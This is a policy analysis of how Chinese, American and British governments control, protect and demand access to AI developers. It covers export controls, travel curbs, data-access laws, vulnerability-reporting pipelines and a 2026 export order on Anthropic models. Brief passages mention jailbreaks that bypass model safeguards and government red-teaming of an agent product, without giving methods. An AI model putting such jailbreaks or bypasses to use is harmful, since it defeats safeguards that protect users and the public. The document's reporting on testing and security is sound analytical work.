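Beijing has since proposed controls on models, though narrower ones than the talks suggested. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled technology exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights and core private technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least 2 trillion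 parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

No Chinese model would meet the computing threshold yet, since the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, pass the size threshold. The ranking threshold could cover many more, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data". If that condition applies throughout, the rule would be much narrower, and its scope would depend on how regulators classify training data.

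Foreigners could still use the models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The most sensitive systems may be an exception, because Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists models trained on core data and offered as services among the technologies that companies couldn't export at all. Technology that is already public would also be exempt from the restrictions.

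The consultation closed on 15 November, and the changes were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, one requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list appears, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This covers licensing a technology abroad, selling it or passing control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk notes that the ownership rule effectively makes the Manus decision a general rule, since a company couldn't escape it by moving to Singapore. The broadcaster's account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

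The October package doesn't include the proposed offence of AI theft, and no public measure appears to have created it since July. The Counter-Espionage Law can already cover theft for a foreign service, so the new offence would matter more for leaks with no foreign link, such as an engineer taking training code to a domestic rival. It would give labs a stronger deterrent against theft by departing staff. But it could also turn an ordinary dispute between companies into a national security investigation, giving officers reason to examine the lab's systems and the stolen technology.

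The export controls would do little to prevent theft because they restrict only what a developer transfers willingly, through a sale, a licence or the release of a model for anyone to download. They could give labs more to defend, because a developer that now publishes its weights would have to keep its best ones secret, and pay to protect them, if it couldn't get an export licence. In the short term, the draft may instead encourage companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because it exempts public technology.

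The state's gain is clearer, because officials can decide which foreign customers receive a model. Companies already give the recipient, the intended use and the secrecy grade of the technology on the registration form, though they don't appear to have to submit their weights. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is using the interim system to gather data before it decides what to license. Under the exit regulations, breaking an export rule is the first condition for a ban on the technology ground, so each technology added to the list gives officials another possible reason to stop an engineer from leaving.

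### What the controls cost

Bloomberg suggested in May that the travel rule could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers. Its sources had not observed either effect.

*China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, an *Economist* article republished by Hindustan Times, reported that Chinese founders were still moving to Singapore in early December, but more discreetly. Some arrived with little more than an idea and built their companies there from the start. Several newcomers gave the reported curbs on relatives as a reason not to go back, and one called the atmosphere in China "suffocating". The continued moves conflict with the view of Sherlock Xia, of the law firm Yenlex, who told AFP that the Manus order had sent a "clear signal" that companies could no longer shed their Chinese identity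 by relocating.

A few interviews can't show how much the controls contributed to founders leaving, and the founders also have strong commercial reasons to go. The managers of one Singapore company with engineers in Chengdu estimated that investors would value it ten to fifteen times higher in America than in China. Shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen 91% and 85% from their highs for the year. The article's claim that China has already passed laws banning the export of frontier models is also wrong, because those laws were still in draft.

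An engineer who emigrates after leading a training run takes far more of a lab's secrets than one who emigrates at 24. Controls that make people leave sooner might therefore reduce the loss of secrets but weaken labs' research, because China would lose people who would have made its next advances.

Labs also lose what their researchers would have learned abroad. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, told CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning knowledge that people pass on by working and talking together. American visa restrictions add to this loss. China's own restrictions keep its labs' methods from spreading abroad, but a developer that trails the leading American labs may lose more by missing foreign methods than it gains by protecting its own.

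### Whether the Ministry of State Security is involved

None of these reports or official texts attributes a control to the MSS. The table lists the source of each account and the agency named in it.

| Date | Measure | Source | Agency named |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the US and report trips | *Wall Street Journal*, people familiar with the matter | None |
| March 2025 | Passports and investor screening at DeepSeek | Insiders, via The Decoder | Zhejiang officials, for the screening |
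| March 2026 | Exit bans on two Manus co-founders | *Financial Times* | None |
| April 2026 | Order to unwind the Manus sale | Official statement | NDRC |
| April 2026 | Guidance to refuse US capital | The Next Web, no source given | NDRC and others |
| May 2026 | Approval before travel | Bloomberg, people familiar with the matter | None |
| July 2026 | Talks on model access and AI theft | Reuters, three people | Ministry of Commerce, NDRC |
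| July 2026 | Exit and entry regulations | Official text | State Council, Ministry of Commerce and others |
| September 2026 | Approval for some families | Bloomberg, people familiar with the matter | None |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls and registration | Official text | Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology |

The named agencies are mostly economic ones, which fits measures on investment and exports. Only the published regulations name an agency for any of the travel controls. Bloomberg asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to comment on both of its travel reports, which suggests that its reporters thought the ministry was involved. The ministry didn't reply.

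The argument that the MSS is involved in the travel controls is based on their similarity to its other work. The debriefings reported in 2025 resemble the travel rules for key units, and the ministry can already impose exit bans under the Counter-Espionage Law. The MSS is a State Council department, so it could be among the "relevant" departments that decide on bans under the new regulations. An economic ministry that wanted to know which engineers foreign intelligence services were targeting would probably have to ask the MSS.

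This makes it likely that state security organs at least advise on the travel lists, but other explanations also fit the facts. An industry ministry could choose the people and ask their employers to enforce the rule, or the police could impose the bans through the immigration authorities, which they oversee. A written notice under the new regulations would show which authority had imposed a particular ban, but in a case involving the MSS, officials could probably withhold it under the national security exception.

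## Evidence that the state has used its access

It is also uncertain whether Chinese officials have ever taken data or technology from AI developers. Article 35 of the Data Security Law gives state security organs the power to demand data, but critics of Chinese AI companies often treat that power as proof that officials have made a demand, and any demand as proof that the company complied. A letter from the Hangzhou bureau asking DeepSeek for a user's chats would document a demand. Proving that DeepSeek handed the chats over would take further evidence, such as a court file that quotes them. Companies can also volunteer help, so a handover doesn't always imply a demand.

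The table grades the cases discussed below on this scale.

| What the state may have obtained | Strongest evidence in these cases |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek users' data | A power to demand it, plus an unnamed US official's claim that DeepSeek shares it |
| DeepSeek's help with military and intelligence work | The same official's claim, based partly on records that Reuters couldn't verify |
| Unreleased model weights | A power to demand them |
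| Software flaws found by companies in general | A standing legal demand, one case of enforcement, and companies known to comply |
| The use of those flaws by state hackers | An MSS office with access to the reports; actual use is inferred |

### The House report on DeepSeek

In April 2025, the US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused the company of funnelling Americans' data to China, citing its privacy policy, press reports and tests by security researchers.

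The privacy policy is the firmest of these. In it, DeepSeek acknowledges that it stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters. The committee adds that DeepSeek collects device details and the way a person types. Chinese officers could therefore obtain a foreign user's conversations without help from anyone abroad. But the committee bases its argument on where the servers are and what Chinese law allows. It cites no request for such data and no agency that received any.

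The committee also relies on code in DeepSeek's web login page. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found that the code contained obscured links to systems owned by China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators have barred from the American market. Two academics confirmed the links at the request of the Associated Press (Tau 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). Neither they nor Feroot saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they couldn't rule it out for other users. They didn't examine the phone app.

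The China Mobile systems handle authentication, and one of the academics, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. The code may just serve customers in China who sign in with a China Mobile number, which would be much less alarming, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The committee conceded in its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". It was less careful in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which claimed that DeepSeek "covertly funnels" American user data to the Chinese Communist Party. The transfer to China was not covert, because DeepSeek had disclosed it in its privacy policy, and the committee had no evidence that the party received the data.

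Researchers cited by the committee also found that DeepSeek sent much of its data without proper encryption, so anyone on the network path could read it, including foreign intelligence services. This is a serious failure of lab-funded security, but it is weak evidence that the Chinese state has used its access, because the state could ask for the same data on the servers instead of intercepting it.

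Data protection authorities can require a company to answer questions, so their findings deserve more weight than a congressional press release. Italy lacked information on how DeepSeek used personal data, so it blocked the app in January 2025. South Korea suspended new downloads in February. Its regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts elsewhere without their consent, but the recipient was another company, an affiliate of ByteDance.

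The Chinese government's main reply came in February 2025, when a foreign ministry spokesman said it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. A request under Article 35 would be legal, so this statement could be true even if officers collected chat logs from DeepSeek every week.

### The claim about military and intelligence work

In June 2025, a senior State Department official went further than the committee, telling Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's "surveillance apparatus". According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters report, the official spoke anonymously to discuss US government information.

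If true, this would be a handover, the highest level on the scale. But the official didn't say which agency received the information, whether it covered foreign users, or how the US government knew. "Statistics" could mean anything from daily user totals to lists of people who asked about Taiwan. DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries didn't respond either.

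The official offered more support for the military claim, saying that procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Chinese defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify this. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. DeepSeek publishes its main models, so a military institute can download and run one without telling the company, and a tender for servers that can run these models would also mention DeepSeek. The official said that the support went beyond access to open models and that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but didn't produce a contract or an invoice that would confirm this.

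The word "willingly" also matters, because a company that chooses to sell services to the military is a supplier, as many American technology companies are. Such sales would show a close relationship with the state, but not that officials had used the National Intelligence Law or any other power to compel help.

### What American agencies have said since

Later American statements contain new accusations but little public confirmation of this one. In December 2025, nine US lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek and other firms to its list of companies that allegedly assist the Chinese military, so DeepSeek was still not on the list six months after the official spoke. The delay may reflect trade diplomacy more than doubts about the evidence.

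The Department of Homeland Security then banned DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies in an order dated 26 July 2026, which it published in October. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) quotes the notice's reasons: the servers are in China, Chinese law gives the government "extensive authority" to access private infrastructure, and DeepSeek may track users. National Herald's *US bars government agencies from using China's DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports that the department also warned that sensitive information could reach China. These are reasonable grounds for a ban, since a government doesn't have to wait for a leak. But this is again an argument about what the Chinese state has the legal power to do, and it neither repeats nor supports the claim that DeepSeek was already sharing user data.

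Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, according to *США запретили федеральным ведомствам использовать DeepSeek* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. She didn't say whether officials had obtained data from the company.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models through large-scale distillation. PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), a partisan article, quotes the advisory at length, including its statement that the companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called the allegations "groundless", according to dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities*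 (2026).

The claim that officials knew about distillation is much weaker than a claim that they had access to the labs. They could have learned about it from research papers, industry gossip or American newspapers, which had covered it since early 2025. They might also have learned about it from the developers, in which case some information would have passed from the labs to the state. The quoted passage does not indicate which explanation the agencies had in mind.

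Four of the founders of Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, worked on an AI project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, links to Chinese intelligence, according to Seyfferth (2026), who summarised a Bloomberg investigation for the German site Dr. Web. Shared funding can create personal contacts that make later cooperation easier, but it doesn't show that Zhipu gave anyone its model weights or its customers' data.

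The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force in a joint report on Chinese AI models in November 2026. The report's five main findings concern American reliance on Chinese models, distillation, Beijing's support for open models and the risks of using them. None is that the state has taken data from a developer. The report also has a classified annex, so the American government may know more than it has published.

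### What developers disclose

A developer's own disclosures could be better evidence than a rival government's accusation. DeepSeek's privacy policy of December 2024 allowed the company to share user information with public authorities to comply with the law or government requests. Many companies have a similar clause. Users can learn from it that DeepSeek would comply with a request, but not whether the company has ever received one.

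Zhipu and MiniMax have also had to describe their legal risks to investors in the documents for their Hong Kong share listings. Lawyers draft these risk factors to protect the company from later claims, and tend to include everything a regulator might do. A warning that the authorities could demand data under the Data Security Law would only repeat the statute. A statement that the company had, or had not, received a particular order would be much more informative, since investors can sue over a false one.

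The most useful disclosure would be a regular count of how many government requests the developer received and how often it complied. Neither the House Select Committee nor the State Department official cited such a count for DeepSeek. Even a published count could mislead, because a developer bound by the secrecy duty in the National Intelligence Law might lawfully report police requests in fraud cases and leave out everything from the MSS.

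A developer can also reduce the data it is able to hand over. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) announced that Zhipu would offer a "no data retention" option to customers of its model platform. If Zhipu deletes the prompts, an officer can't obtain them later. The option would protect customers less against an officer who asked Zhipu to start recording a particular account. Customers also have to trust Zhipu to delete the data. The announcement, which appeared in a state newspaper, covers business users of the platform and doesn't mention users of the company's free chatbot.

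### How reports of software flaws reach the ministry

The best-documented channel from companies to Chinese intelligence passes on information about software flaws. A flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed can let hackers into any system that runs the software. Intelligence services value these flaws and need a steady supply of new ones because makers keep fixing the old ones.

In July 2021, the internet regulator, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued rules on flaws in "network products". They took effect that September. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced what happens to a report under these rules:

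1. A company doing business in China learns of a flaw in its product and has 48 hours to report it to MIIT's database.
2. MIIT passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT, the national emergency response centre. The study does not establish how quickly.
3. CNCERT puts the information into its own database, the CNVD, and gives its "technology collaboration organisations" access.
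4. One of those organisations is the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau.

The CNVD list also includes Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that researchers have tied to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches cyber attack and defence. QAX, which tracked the January 2025 attacks on DeepSeek, is also on the list and runs a separate flaw database that feeds the CNVD. A private Chinese security company that a lab calls in may therefore regularly exchange information with the state.

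The rules always require companies to report flaws, and there is evidence that officials enforce them. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, and told the tool's maintainers. MIIT suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, so officials have already penalised a leading AI developer under this system. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, and Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the duty to report seems to cover flaws researchers find in other companies' code.

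Companies do comply with the rule. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on MIIT's list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial control products. At least one foreign company said it received no reports about its products in return, while the number of reports reaching it from China fell sharply. The rule gets the top grade on the scale used here because officials demanded something and companies handed it over.

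The MSS also gets flaws more directly, through its own database, the CNNVD, whose private "technical support units" must supply them to keep their membership. A company in the top tier needs at least 20 researchers and must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The programme grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership minimums that these companies give the ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. They did not count actual submissions, which the database doesn't attribute to companies. Companies choose to apply for membership, so this channel is evidence of cooperation more than of compulsion.

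### Whether state hackers use the reports

An MSS office can read a report without using it to hack anyone, so researchers have looked for evidence of use in patterns in the data. In 2017, the American security company Recorded Future found that the MSS database published critical flaws later than expected, and concluded that the ministry was probably giving them to its hackers first. The ministry then removed historical data from its website. This concealment makes the finding more convincing, although officials might also have wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

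For the 2021 reporting rules, the main evidence comes from Microsoft. Its *Digital Defense Report* (2022) describes an increase in attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown flaws, and calls this a "likely" result of the rules. In November 2022, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, stated as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government in its espionage.

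Microsoft's claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It drew on less than a year of data, and Cary and Del Rosso caution that this does not make a trend, but their conclusion still treats the increase as a sign that hackers are using the reports. The groups might also have hired more researchers, bought more flaws or used ones they had been saving, and Microsoft might have become better at noticing. Connecting the increase to the rules would require a case in which a company reported a flaw to MIIT and state hackers used it shortly afterwards.

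State hackers might also have little time to use a reported flaw before it is fixed. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that companies in 2018 and 2019 took nine days on average to fix one. If MIIT receives the report on the second day, the hackers would have about a week, and less if the ministries are slow to share the report. But many customers install fixes late, and the hackers might learn of flaws that the products' makers never hear about. The database for industrial control systems published several hundred flaws a year between 2018 and 2020 but only ten in 2022, which Cary and Del Rosso take as a sign that manufacturers weren't receiving the reports.

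The system also has a defensive use. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can write rules to detect attacks on a flaw before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso accept that this would give China an advantage over the voluntary American system, though they couldn't confirm that the companies have such access. An AI lab that hires one of these companies could benefit. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* emphasises offence and describes a system that feeds new exploits directly to the government.

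### What the rule means for AI developers

MIIT's platform had five specialised databases in 2023, none of them for AI. They covered general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology used by the government, connected vehicles and mobile apps. An AI developer's phone app would still fit under mobile apps, and the software that serves its models to customers would probably count as a network product.

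It is less clear whether the rule covers flaws in the model itself. When a prompt makes a chatbot ignore its safety training, no code has failed in the usual sense, and the rule's drafters probably weren't thinking of such cases. A developer that received a report of one would have to guess whether to notify MIIT, and officials could later decide that it had guessed wrong.

For developers, the rule may matter more because of the flaws their models can find. Chen's article raised concerns about American models that discover software flaws, and Chinese labs are presumably trying to build similar ones. If the duty covers other companies' code, as the Log4j case suggests, a lab whose model found 500 flaws in foreign software could have to report all of them to MIIT within two days. The state would then gain much of the model's value as a hacking tool without asking for its weights. This is an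 inference, and it depends on how officials would apply the rule to flaws that a model found.

The rule could also expose a lab's code. The mobile-app database has a team that helps companies fix flaws that have gone unfixed too long. Cary and Del Rosso write that the rules in some cases give officials access to companies' internal code repositories, but that it is unclear when and how far the state gets involved. A repository for a chatbot app would not usually contain training code or weights. Still, an engineer from a state centre working in a company's code could learn more than from a written report.

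### What happens to secrets in state custody

A developer can't prevent a leak from state custody by spending more on its own security. Two large leaks from Chinese state bodies and their contractors give some idea of the risk.

In February 2024, someone posted on the code-sharing site GitHub hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese agencies. The files included staff chats, contracts, product manuals and lists of victims. The *Washington Post* reported that one spreadsheet listed 95 gigabytes of stolen Indian immigration data. The leak mostly showed what i-Soon had stolen and for whom, and did not include all of the stolen data. But whoever took the files had enough access to copy the staff's private conversations.

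The leaked files also include a chat in which i-Soon employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for software flaws that researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chat doesn't show whether the ministry agreed to the request.

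Contractors like i-Soon create more places where a secret can leak. State bodies hire hackers at provincial and city level, according to the Dutch site ccinfo.nl. US prosecutors charged several i-Soon employees in March 2025 and said the company had worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two security ministries. A developer that gives data to one bureau cannot know which contractors will see it.

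In mid-2022, an anonymous seller on a hacking forum offered what he said was a Shanghai police database with records on a billion people, for ten bitcoin, then about $200,000. The sample he posted contained names, addresses, identity numbers and summaries of police cases. Several people in the sample confirmed their details when journalists telephoned them. Security researchers said the database had been open to the internet for more than a year through a link that needed no password. Shanghai's authorities never publicly confirmed the leak, and no one has independently verified all billion records. The reported mistake was similar to DeepSeek's in January 2025, when it left a database exposed, but on a far larger scale.

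Neither case involved an AI developer's weights or code, so they can't show how often the state loses such things. They do weaken the argument that large files are hard to steal. Size helps a defender only if someone is monitoring network traffic, and the seller claimed to have 23 terabytes of police data, more than the weights of even a very large model take up.

An agency would probably guard an unreleased model better than Shanghai's police guarded their records. Many officers need to search a police database every day, while a copied model might be kept on an isolated network with a dozen users. The protection would weaken if the agency wanted to use the model, because it would need computing power and engineers. It might hire a contractor to supply both, and the developer would then depend on the security of a company it had never heard of.

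MIIT's flaw database is a more immediate custody risk for AI developers because they may already have to contribute to it. It describes weaknesses that companies haven't yet fixed. Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States against building a similar database, partly because foreign intelligence services would want to break into it. American intelligence services have the same reason to target MIIT's.

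## What Western governments provide and demand

American and British agencies also protect AI developers and make demands on them. Most of their help is voluntary, and they have much less control than Chinese agencies over where a developer's staff can go. On paper, their powers to collect intelligence are also narrower than China's. Yet in two disputes in 2026, the US government used trade and procurement law to put severe pressure on Anthropic, a leading developer.

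### Help for American developers

The FBI handles counterintelligence inside the United States, so it does much of what the MSS does for Chinese labs for American ones. Its field offices brief companies on foreign spying and can warn a firm that a foreign service is targeting it. The FBI can't search a lab's network without the lab's consent or legal authority, usually a warrant. This keeps officers out of the lab's systems, but it also lets a careless lab ignore the advice.

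The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, publishes guidance with other agencies, including advice from April 2024 on running AI systems securely and protecting their weights. The NSA also gives defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. A company qualifies if it has a Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information, so a developer that avoids military work may miss some of the most practical help.

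Agencies often classify the most useful warnings, those that identify the attacker and the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that developers lack access to classified threat intelligence. A lab with classified contracts can get security clearances for some staff, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to every report about their employer. Chinese labs may face the same problem with the MSS.

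The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

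That was real security help, but most of the centre's tests measure what a malicious user could do with a model, not whether a spy could steal it. The tests also show officials what an unreleased model can do, although testers can usually run them without taking a copy of the model's weights.

Prosecutors get involved after a theft. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. He began copying files in 2022, and Google didn't discover it until late 2023.

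Ding's conviction should deter other engineers, but it couldn't undo the theft. He spent months in China while Google still employed him. A debriefing like those Chinese officials reportedly require might have exposed him earlier, though he could have lied.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help leading developers guard against hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. The plan set no budget or deadline for either, so it falls far short of the costly programme of government help that Nevo proposed. The most visible help since then has been the September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. Public advisories can help labs recognise a technique, but each lab still has to block suspicious accounts itself.

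### Help for British developers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a free service that alerts organisations to signs of malicious activity on their networks. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on staff, premises and investors. Its guidance for technology start-ups covers risks similar to those addressed by China's key-unit rules, but private companies can usually choose whether to follow it.

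The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work to CAISI and sometimes collaborates with it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment in July 2026 of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. Such results help defenders judge how quickly attackers' tools are improving.

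AISI also tests unreleased American models. In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the institute, US agencies and private testers tried to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Anthropic said that these tests and its own took thousands of hours in total. A developer that agrees to such tests shows its model to two governments before release and has to trust both with what they learn.

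### What officials can compel

American and British law divides compelled assistance among many separate powers. The table covers the five that matter most to an AI developer.

| Power | What it can compel | Approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Foreigners' communications, and the help needed to collect them | A special court approves the programme's rules each year, but not each target |
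| National security letter | A customer's name, address, length of service and billing records | A senior FBI official |
| CLOUD Act | Data a provider controls, wherever it is stored | Depends on the order; a judge for a warrant |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, and information about an industry | No court |
| UK technical capability notice | The technical means to carry out later warrants | A minister and a judicial commissioner |

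Under Section 702, the government may target foreigners outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence. It sends directives to communications providers, which must supply the data and any help needed to obtain it. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to communications equipment, which probably covers chatbot companies. The government uses the power routinely, and reported about 290,000 targets in 2024. Congress has to renew Section 702 periodically. The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026, but orders the court has already approved can stay in force after the statute expires.

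A company can challenge a directive in the special court, whose proceedings are mostly secret. Yahoo did so in 2007 under a predecessor law and lost in 2008, after the government had sought fines of $250,000 a day. The case shows that an American company can refuse to comply long enough to get a hearing, but that it risks large fines by doing so.

National security letters are much narrower, because the FBI can't use them to obtain the contents of a conversation. The FBI must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. It can forbid the company to disclose the letter, but the company can contest both the demand and the secrecy in court.

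The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether American warrants cover data stored abroad. Officers still need a warrant for a user's chats, but an American developer can't refuse a valid one on the grounds that the chats are stored in Ireland. The act also allows agreements with other countries, and the one with Britain lets British authorities send orders directly to American providers.

The Defense Production Act is the hardest to apply to AI. It lets the US president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders, which works well for steel or ammunition. Officials might argue that access to a model is a service covered by the act. No court has decided whether they could use it to make a developer retrain its model or remove its safeguards.

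President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, test results and the measures protecting their weights. While it was in force, the order worked somewhat like China's reporting rules for "important data". President Trump repealed it on his first day in office (Chander 2026, *The National Security Internet*).

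A British technical capability notice can require a provider to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied. Officers still need a separate warrant to obtain the messages. The law's definition of a provider covers many online services, possibly including chatbots. A notice would matter most to a developer that offered encrypted chats its own staff couldn't read.

Recipients of a notice must not disclose it without permission. After reportedly receiving one, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025 and took the matter to a specialist tribunal. An AI developer could likewise withdraw a product from Britain, but that would leave its British users with less protection.

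Suppose the FBI made the three requests considered earlier under Chinese law: one user's chat logs, an unreleased model's weights and two engineers' help. It could obtain the logs with a warrant, or under Section 702 if the user was a foreigner abroad. The weights would be harder to obtain, because none of these intelligence powers is designed for taking a company's product. The FBI could use a warrant if the weights were evidence of a crime, but investigating one user wouldn't normally require a copy of the whole model.

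Officers could demand some technical help in carrying out an order. In 2016 the FBI went further and obtained a court order requiring Apple's engineers to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and fought the order. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided how far such demands can go.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

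On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

Anthropic had announced both models only days before. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5 to selected users, such as cybersecurity defenders.

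The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, with which it tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which also covered transfers within the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

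Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the two models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The government said it was concerned about a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a "trusted partner" had found it, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, saying that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that a demonstration had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

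Anthropic also argued that recalling a widely used model over such a finding would essentially stop new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and neither side published enough for outsiders to judge the jailbreak. The argument still has some force, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

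Anthropic sent co-founder Tom Brown to lead negotiations with the administration. Going to court would have been difficult because American export-control law exempts such decisions from much of the usual judicial review of government agencies. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* describes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

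The order is therefore no longer in force. Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal. It is unclear how closely officials examined the model during those 18 days. None of the accounts mentions officials taking its weights or its users' data.

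The episode affected OpenAI too. It was launching GPT-5.6 that month and complied with a similar government request to limit the initial release to a small group of partners, while warning that this shouldn't become the long-term default. The government didn't need to issue a public order. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks, so it had good reason to accept an informal request, as a Chinese developer would.

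The order did little to protect Anthropic's secrets from spies. It mainly targeted foreigners' use of the models, whose weights Anthropic already kept private. Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models that summer, but they faced an additional problem because many Chinese firms publish their weights.

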